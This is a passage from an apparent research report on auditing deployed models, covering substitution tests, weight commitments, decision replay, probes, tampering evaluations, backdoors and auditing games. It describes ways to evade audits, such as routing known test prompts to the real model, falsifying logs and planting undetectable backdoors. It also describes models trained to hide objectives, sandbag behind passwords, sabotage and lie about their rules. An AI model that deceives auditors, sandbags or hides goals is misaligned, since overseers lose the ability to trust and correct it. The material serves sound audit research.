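For example, if the provider diverts 10% of requests to a substitute, and half of the substitute's answers are ones the real model would almost never give, 60 queries give a 95% chance of catching it. But if the real model also gives the substitute's answers fairly often, a single answer proves little. The number of queries needed then grows with 1/ε², where ε is the diverted share, so halving that share quadruples the number of queries.

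They tested this on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. When 30% of the answers came from a substitute, a test using 80 queries detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases without substitution. These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were close relatives, which are also a natural choice for a provider that wants to save money unnoticed.

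Changed instructions cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Providers often add a system prompt, hidden text that tells the model how to behave, before the user's message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried three system prompts on each of five small models without changing the models' weights. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and Zhu and colleagues' test did so in 8. For three of the models, a system prompt containing only a single space caused a false alarm in Gao and colleagues' test.

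Wang and colleagues' own test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which it picks. These preferences come mostly from training, so a new system prompt seldom changes them. The test had one false alarm in 15 and distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models, but it too can miss partial substitution. A provider passed when it sent half of the requests for GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

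When a test flags a new system prompt, whether that is a false alarm depends on what the auditor wants to know, because the weights are the same but customers may get quite different behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists new system prompts alongside fine-tuning and quantisation as changes to a deployed model. An auditor who knows what the system prompt should be can test for it separately. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method that compares answers produced under two system prompts and uses random shuffles to judge whether they differ.

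A provider that recognises the test prompts can defeat any of these tests by sending those prompts to the real model and everything else to the substitute. Zhu and colleagues therefore use ordinary user prompts, but they have not tried their test against a provider who knows how it works. The auditor also needs a reference copy that it can trust, unless it is comparing a service with its own past. For a lender's private model, only the lender can supply that copy.

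### Committing to a file

Suppose the lender learns that the auditor will look for postcode effects and retrains its model before handing it over. The auditor can guard against this by having the lender publish a fingerprint of the weights file, called a commitment, in advance. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight would give a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same string.

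The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the weights unless the model is so simple that a competitor could guess the file and check the guess against the fingerprint. In that case, the lender can add a secret random number to the file before computing the fingerprint and give the number only to the auditor.

When the auditor receives the file, it recomputes the fingerprint. A match proves that the file is the one the lender committed to, but not that the lender's server runs that file or ever has.

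Even if the server runs the committed file, its decisions may depend on things outside that file. For example, the lender might tell the auditor that it approves anyone who scores at least 60, but require 65 in certain postcodes. Or a filter might reject some applicants before the model scores them. Neither would change the weights, so the fingerprint would stay the same. The commitment should therefore also cover the cut-offs, the filters, the code that prepares each application and, for a language model, the system prompt. Cai and colleagues suggest that commitments could be part of a standard protocol for serving language models.

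### Replaying past decisions

The auditor can test whether the committed model made the lender's real decisions by replaying some of them. If the lender logs every application with its score and outcome, the auditor can draw a random sample from the log, run those applications through the committed model and settings, and compare the results with the log.

This would quickly expose a different model. If the lender had swapped two models that agree on 94% of decisions, like Bordt and colleagues' diabetes models, the chance that 50 replayed decisions would all match is

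0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

or less than 5%. Comparing the scores as well would usually reveal the swap sooner, since two models can reach the same decision with different scores.

A special rule that affects few people is harder to find. If 300 replayed decisions all match the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that the committed model reproduces at least 99% of the logged decisions (the rule of three). But a sample of that size would have a 74% chance of missing a rule that changes one decision in 1,000. An auditor who suspects such a rule can take more of the sample from the postcodes or income groups it might affect.

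A dishonest lender could defeat the replay by falsifying the log. It could use one model for customers, run the committed model on the same applications overnight, and record those answers instead, so that every replay would match. It could also record the real refusal but lower the applicant's income in the log until the committed model also refuses. Having the lender commit to each day's log would stop it from rewriting old entries, but not from writing false ones.

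So the auditor again needs a second source to check against the log, such as application forms and decision letters from a sample of applicants, or a few undercover applications of its own. With such checks, replay gives fairly good evidence that the committed model made the decisions. Zero-knowledge proofs could give more direct evidence, as could attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of what it is running.

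Replay is less exact for language models. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models, with each set to always choose the most likely word, which should remove the randomness. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, which they attributed to small variations in GPU calculations and differences between the companies' software. An auditor therefore has to accept near matches, so a slightly altered model might pass. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare the overall pattern of answers from checks that use the server's sampling seed, the number that determines its random choices. An auditor who has the seed can check a particular answer, but the provider has to record the seed.

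### Huawei's source code

British inspectors spent years on a similar problem with telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, examined the source code of Huawei products used in UK networks. Huawei owned the centre, but it operated under an agreement with the British government. A build process converts source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The centre needed to know that the code it inspected had produced the binaries in use, so it tried to build the products itself and compare the results with what Huawei shipped.

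By 2018 this had worked for one of four trial products, according to a report quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The next year's report, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, recorded that no British operator had been able to deploy the verified version of that product, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the inspected code was the code used to build the binaries in UK networks.

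The inspectors had access and skill. The centre's 38 staff evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The problem was Huawei's build process. The machines that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds, some tools could give different results from the same code, and components with the same version number differed significantly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Poor record-keeping was enough to stop the inspectors from making the match, and it could also stop an auditor if a lender doesn't know which weights and settings it used on a given day.

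The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that in 2020 Huawei supplied eight builds whose source code inspectors could easily link to the deployed version. Huawei promised to do the same for all official releases of its carrier products sold into the UK from December 2020, ten years after the inspection centre opened. The board noted that matching source code to a binary doesn't show that the code is secure or well written, and said it could offer only "limited assurance" about the security of the equipment.

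## What do weights and gradients let an auditor check?

If the lender has handed over the file it committed to and the replayed decisions match, the auditor can run computations on the model's weights as well as query the model. How much this adds depends on the kind of model.

### When queries already reveal the weights

A common kind of credit model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

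log-odds = constant + (coefficient 1 × input 1) + … + (coefficient d × input d)

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A model with d inputs has d coefficients and a constant, so the auditor has d + 1 unknowns to find. If the model returns exact probabilities, each query gives one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. The simplest choice is one query with every input set to 0, which gives the constant, and one query for each input with only that input set to 1. For a model with 20 inputs, that makes 21 queries.

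Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They were studying theft, but the arithmetic works equally well for an auditor. They also used 1,150 queries to a commercial service to copy a decision tree trained on the German Credit dataset, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. When they used only the final decisions, without the probabilities, they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

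Suppose the lender's postcode input is 1 for certain districts and 0 elsewhere, and the auditor finds that its coefficient is −0.9. An applicant from elsewhere with a 60% chance of approval has log-odds of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Changing the postcode from 0 to 1 lowers this to −0.49, which gives a probability of

1 / (1 + e^0.49) ≈ 0.38

or about 38%. The coefficient takes the same amount off everyone's log-odds, but the effect on the probability varies. An applicant with a 90% chance would drop only to about 79%.

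This refutes any claim that postcode doesn't matter, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between groups comes from postcode. That depends on where applicants live. If everyone would otherwise have a 60% chance of approval, and 10% of group A and 50% of group B live in the affected districts, the approval rates would be about 58% and 49%. The weights don't contain the 10% and 50% figures, so the auditor also needs data on where applicants in each group live.

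For this kind of model, then, the weights tell an auditor little that it couldn't learn from a few dozen queries.

### What a gradient shows in a neural network

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values it receives, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Recovering the weights of such a network takes many queries. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed about 280,000 queries for a network with 40 inputs and 1,151 weights, and about 8.4 million for a network with about 55,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. Both networks returned their raw outputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that attacks of this type work only on relatively small or simple networks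 that calculate at high precision. Recovering the weights can be even harder if a network returns only a decision. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found neurons in its test networks that almost never switched off. Switching them off could take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

With a neural network, access to the weights gives the auditor information it could not realistically get from queries. Nobody can read the lender's policy off a list of 55,000 numbers, so the auditor has to compute something from them. The most basic thing to compute is the gradient of the score for a particular applicant, which is the rate at which the score changes with each input. A single calculation that runs backwards through the network gives all these rates at once.

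The difficulty is that this rate may hold only close to that applicant. As Shen and colleagues set out, a network of this design behaves like a single linear formula only as long as no neuron switches on or off. Suppose the lender's network contains one neuron that combines postcode with income (in thousands of euros):

neuron = max(0, postcode + (30 − income) / 10)

log-odds = everything else − 0.9 × neuron

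The table shows three applicants who live outside the affected districts, so that their postcode input is 0.

| Income | Neuron if postcode is 0 | Neuron if postcode is 1 | Gradient for postcode | Real change in log-odds if postcode becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 1 | 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| €35,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| €50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is right for the applicants on €20,000 and €50,000, but a lender who showed the auditor only the second applicant's gradient would mislead the auditor about the others. For the applicant on €35,000, the gradient is zero even though postcode matters. This is because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas postcode jumps from 0 to 1 and the neuron switches on partway through that jump.

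An auditor who wants to know how postcode affects a given applicant's result should therefore change the postcode and run the model again, which requires only query access. Gradients are more useful for choosing which applicants to test.

### Searching for failures

In a gradient-guided search, the auditor first chooses a quantity to maximize. For the lender, this could be the difference between an application's score with one postcode and with the other. The auditor starts from any application and computes how this difference changes with income, age, loan amount and the other inputs, then moves each input a little in the direction that widens the difference, and repeats both steps.

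In the example above, a search that starts at €35,000 would lower the income step by step until the difference reached its maximum of 0.9, at €30,000. The auditor would then have a specific pair of applications that refutes the claim that postcode has no effect. But a search that starts at €50,000 would stay there, because the neuron is off for both postcodes and the gradient is zero. The auditor would have no sign that the problem lies at lower incomes. Auditors start from many points for this reason, but a real network may have thousands of neurons, and they can't try every combination. A failed search shows only that this method didn't find a problem from these starting points.

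An auditor without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time, which takes d + 1 queries per step for a model with d inputs. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones for this reason. Access to the weights saves few queries when a model has 20 inputs, but very many when it processes photographs, with a separate input for every pixel.

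Searching is harder with language models because a word can't be changed by a small amount. One solution is to use the gradient to estimate which replacement words might work, then try them. Casper and colleagues note that prompts found this way often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. People and black-box programs tend to find prompts in ordinary language, and some of their methods are about as effective as the white-box ones. An auditor who uses only one kind of search will probably miss failures that the other would find.

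Gradients from one model can also help to attack another. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching for attacks that worked on a model with public weights, then trying them on the private models. So an auditor with only black-box access can still benefit from gradients, but only if the two models share a weakness.

### Proofs that cover every input

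For some models, an auditor with the weights can prove that a certain kind of failure does not exist, rather than only search for it. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) does this for individual fairness, which means that any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, would get the same decision. The auditor could run the same check with postcode instead of race.

The auditor gives the problem to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The conditions describe two copies of the network whose inputs are identical except for postcode and whose decisions differ. If the solver finds such values, they describe a pair of applicants that the auditor can show to the lender. If it proves that none exist, the lender's claim is true for every possible applicant. The solver may also run out of time, in which case the auditor learns nothing.

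Running out of time is a serious problem because each neuron can be on or off, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. That is 1,024 for 10 neurons and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Fairify divides the possible applicants into groups, such as those with incomes between €20,000 and €25,000. Many neurons are always off within a group, so Fairify can leave them out. Biswas and Rajan tried this on 25 networks and settled most of their questions within an hour each, whereas a leading solver on its own had not done so in days.

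Fairify also has a faster option that removes neurons that are almost always off. The proof then applies to the trimmed network, not the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer could use the trimmed one. An auditor would need to check that the lender had done so.

Lenders can make the proof easier by planning for it before they train the model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with networks that Fairify has already proved fair and trains them in a way that keeps them provably fair for all inputs.

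Larger networks are much harder to verify. In their report on that year's contest between verification tools, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call neural network verification an open problem. Even proofs need careful interpretation, because many tools reason about exact numbers while computers round them. Earlier contests accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of meeting the conditions, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer allow this, but Ladner and colleagues concede that results in very close cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

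The auditor also has to be able to write the property as a condition on numbers. This is easy for "postcode never changes the decision", but nobody knows how to do it for "the model never gives dangerous instructions", so no solver can check that for a language model of any size. A proof about postcode also covers only that input, so a model that uses the applicant's nearest branch could still treat districts differently and pass.

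### Probes and changes to activations

The auditor may also want to know whether the lender's network infers which group an applicant belongs to without being given that information. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations.

The auditor takes a few thousand applications from people whose group it knows, runs them through the network, and records the activations at one layer. It trains the probe on most of these records and tests it on the rest. If the two groups are equally common and the probe is right 90% of the time, the activations must contain information about group membership.

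Even if a probe can predict an applicant's group from the network's activations, the network may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. The lender's network receives postcode as an input, so a probe on an early layer could probably predict an applicant's group even if the later layers didn't use postcode.

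To find out whether the network uses the information, the auditor has to intervene. It can remove the part of the activations that the probe relies on, run the rest of the network as normal, and see whether any decisions change.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma 2 9B factual statements, such as ones about cities and inventors, and told it to answer deceptively. They used an existing probe that detects whether a statement is true, and a sparse autoencoder that breaks the model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched what the probe was reading, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them, measured with gradients. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

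Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had little to do with the model's answers. This was one probe on one fairly small model, and the mismatch could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

Interventions can mislead an auditor too. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. This made the model more inclined to answer "false", but no more accurate. An auditor who only counted the changed answers might have concluded that these features controlled the model's lying. Tiwari and colleagues also cite studies in which highly accurate probes had picked up on the format of the task, and in which features that seemed to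 represent reasoning often just tracked particular words.

A probe that fails can also be informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a language model tells people what they want to hear. Suppose a user mentions being conservative or liberal, and no classifier can predict which from the model's activations. Then the model is probably not tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of answers that look impartial, but a more powerful classifier than the ones the auditor tried might succeed.

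Auditors can also stress-test a model by using gradients to search for small changes to its activations that would make it fail, such as by answering a request it normally refuses. This search is easier than searching for words because activations are numbers that can be changed by small amounts. Casper and colleagues argue that it also makes some failures easier to find, because a model's activations represent concepts more directly than its inputs do. However, there may be no prompt that would produce the altered activations, so the auditor should follow up any failure with real prompts. Passing the test gives some reassurance, although most of the evidence that this carries over to real inputs comes from models that process images.

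### Fine-tuning as a test of ability

Suppose a company claims that its language model has no dangerous knowledge of biology. If the model refuses questions about dangerous biology or answers them badly, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not show it. The auditor often can't tell which by querying the model, because they may not have found the right prompt. With white-box access, the auditor can train the model a little further and see whether the knowledge appears.

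The most thorough test of this idea is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). They started with Llama 3 8B, a language model with public weights, and applied eight published methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous biology. They took eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each method and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 kinds of attack. Five searched for prompts, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

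The original model got 70% of the questions right on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would give about 25%. The method that removed the knowledge with the least damage to the model's other abilities lowered the score to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so an auditor limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps.

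Fine-tuning might teach the model the answers rather than reveal what it already knew. With so few examples, this can't explain much of the recovery, but it is a bigger concern if an auditor trains for longer. The auditor can check by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge. If that model improves just as much, the result shows only that the training material taught the answers well.

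Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict how a model would respond to prompt attacks that nobody had tried. Queries alone can't set an upper limit on how badly a model can behave, because an auditor may not have found its worst behaviour. For each of the 65 models, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, which it kept secret from the authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

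An auditor could therefore use the result of fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a determined user might get out of the model, though the estimate can be too low, as it was for five models in the second comparison. Tampering also improved predictions when Che and colleagues combined it with prompt attacks, raising the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case results from 0.77 to 0.83.

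All 65 models came from the same small original, and many were successive checkpoints of the same training run, so they are not 65 independent pieces of evidence. A second experiment used nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two.

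Later work tested more models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with public weights, including five specially trained to withstand attacks. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept only those that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and every model's harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack.

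Without the limit on lost ability, some attacks produced models that would answer any harmful request but were too damaged to give useful help. An auditor who recorded only whether the model complied would have overstated the danger.

The implications of these results for an audit depend on how people can access the model. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the auditor's fine-tuning, so the recovered ability is available to users. If the company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, the result is better treated as a worst case, which would matter most if someone stole the weights.

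If an ability doesn't appear after fine-tuning, the auditor still can't be sure that it is absent. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to keep an ability hidden through one kind of training, but another kind quickly recovered it. An auditor should therefore try more than one kind of training.

### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

All these methods can miss things. There is also a theoretical limit that better methods would not remove. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm secretly builds in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, will get it approved. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

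Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain training methods, the firm can hide such a backdoor so well that no feasible computation could distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

The theorem covers only a few training methods, which produce fairly simple networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to a wider range of models, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that construction far from practical. Their own result applies to a class of deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. The weights of the tampered and honest versions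 are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell them apart. Their backdoor serves a different purpose from the earlier ones, letting its owner find very different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. They need a cryptographic assumption only to show that nobody else could find such inputs.

This rules out certifying that an inspection of the weights has excluded every hidden behaviour in any model whatsoever, but it does not mean that auditors should expect undetectable backdoors in ordinary credit models.

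An auditor that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that in the backdoors that can't be detected by inspecting the weights, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An auditor that could supply those numbers, and verify that the trainer had used them, would prevent this kind of backdoor. Alternatively, the bank could add a little random noise to each application before scoring it, which might stop the secret change from working. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret change could be, and too much noise would make the model useless for honest applicants.

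An auditor with the weights doesn't have to rely on the lender's explanation of its decisions. It can measure the effect of postcode directly and, if the network is small enough, prove that postcode has no effect. For larger models, it has to rely on its own searches, probes and training runs, and finding no effect is weak evidence if these methods would have missed one. The auditor can test the methods by training a copy of the lender's model to penalise certain postcodes, then checking whether a colleague who doesn't know what has changed can find the problem with the same methods.

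## Do auditors with deeper access find more in controlled tests?

In what researchers call an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can measure how often auditors find it and whether extra access helps.

### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early auditing game, run at Anthropic, that others have since imitated. The model in the game had a hidden goal of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can acquire such a goal. Anthropic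 first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played the game found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore repeated the game with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times.

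Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won this game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. That gain came from organising the search better, not from deeper access. Both rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used this game to develop them.

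### Separating the training data from the weights

Anthropic found that two kinds of tool were essential to winning, one that searched the training data by meaning and one that read the model's internals. The tools were not independent, which weakens the evidence that data and weights both matter. The second was a sparse autoencoder, which researchers first have to train on example text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data and failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way of searching the training data. An auditor with the weights but not the data could have built only the version that failed.

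Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a new agent and a new tool. The tool uses two copies of the audited model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the pair until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Training them requires the audited model's weights and some ordinary text, but none of the data that model was trained on.

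Agents that could only talk to the model and use this tool sometimes found the hidden objective. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions of this as an example of a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same ordinary text didn't help.

Searching the training data was quicker, but only for agents that searched the right part of it. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, found them almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

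Some details of the research weaken the case for access to the weights, however. Earlier research had shown which layer of the network the relevant concept appears in, and the tool missed the concept when the researchers trained it on a later layer. An auditor without this knowledge would have had to try several layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. The tool helped agents explain the model's odd habits, but it did not help them find significantly more of them.

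### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AISI ran to test whether auditors can detect it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models imitated a weaker model on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

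The auditors, a blue team of similar size, received the weights, the test results and a weaker model that they knew to be honest. They spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. They could not yet compute gradients or train the models. They received no feedback before a second stage of 80 person-hours, in which they could train each model on up to 16 correct answers per test.

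The table gives the probability the blue team assigned to each model's being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a weak model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

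The team probably exaggerated these figures, since it could win only by giving at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one. Even so, it judged only one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

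The weights had given the team a useful clue. Its probes pointed to deception by Cedar on many tests, and no other model gave such a consistent signal. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and although the team had the access it needed, it had no good way to tell a true signal from a false one. It relied mainly on prompts and transcripts instead, and these misled it.

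Training Cedar worked much better than prompting it. After the team trained Cedar on a single correct answer from a test, its score on that test rose to at least its true level. Prompts had improved Cedar's scores less than those of some honest models. The team also had more time in the second phase, but these results suggest that the improvement came from permission to train Cedar.

A lack of time affected the results for other models. After the game, the organisers found that training Oak on one example would have raised its score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it, but the team hadn't had time to set up training for those tasks. The team never trained Yew either, and doing so would probably have made it less suspicious of that model. More time would not have settled every case, because training can also improve an honest model. Baobab gained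 10 points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it.

The blue team had done better in a 40-hour trial game, in which the red team made little effort to fool it. By reading transcripts, it caught one of the two sandbagging models. It became moderately suspicious of the other and did not accuse any honest model of sandbagging.

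An auditor may not need the weights if a model doesn't try to hide its misbehaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's report and scores identified only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, but it was lost when the auditor summarised thousands of them. The researcher and the automated auditor had the same access, so the difference came from the researcher's judgement about which transcripts to read.

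### Comparing tools with an AI auditor

AuditBench tests auditing tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

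With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% and didn't need the weights. It used a second language model to write many different openings and had the audited model continue them as plain text, without the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One had the audited model write the user's next message, and the other chose the first words of its reply. All three count as black-box tools, but they need an interface that gives the auditor more control than a chat window.

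The same three techniques did not help when the agent had to write the openings itself. The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. So the success rate could vary by more than 20 points depending only on how well the agent used its access.

White-box tools had mixed results. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly less successful. One tool altered activations to make models more honest, but it reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

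The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation when a user raised specific laws. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with the best black-box tools. Other models praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed them but treated other people normally. No white-box tool helped with these, but having the model write the user's messages exposed one of them in 14 of 16 attempts and another in 15. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how it treated different people.

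A later white-box method did about as well as the best black-box tool. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained about 600 copies of a model to have known behaviours. They then trained a small addition to the weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and attached it to the AuditBench models. With this addition, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best black-box tool, so the method's lead over that tool may be only about one point.

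Shenoy and colleagues also tried their method on AISI's two sandbagging models. Some form of sandbagging was described in 33% of these models' answers, compared with about 16% for flawed models that were not sandbagging. The method gave some warning where AISI's team had struggled, but it did not describe the sandbagging accurately.

This method needs the weights and permission to fine-tune. It also works better if the auditor has a copy of the model from before it acquired the flaw. In a test of two behaviours, the models' answers disclosed them 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers had trained the addition on a clean copy, compared with 8% and 10% when the copy already had the flaw. An auditor might therefore want an earlier checkpoint as well as the finished model.

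Other experiments don't show a consistent advantage for either kind of tool:

- *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) finds that information from a model's internals helped auditors in most settings. When auditors asked about the secret directly, however, choosing the first words of the reply worked better. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret knowledge, which leaves little for a white-box tool to read.
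- *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a white-box tool that matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three such tasks.
- *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers 163 models with planted biases. All three white-box methods helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.
- In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits failed to detect a model's hidden allegiance until the auditors knew whom it served, and even then they detected it only occasionally.

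### When the model's own explanation is false

Most of these games don't control how much an auditor can learn by asking the model to explain itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Pando*, in a setting close to the lender's. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts, including the car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a hidden rule based on one to four of these facts. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false rule based on irrelevant facts.

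An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. The table shows how often it was right.

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No training to explain | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The best gradient-based method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

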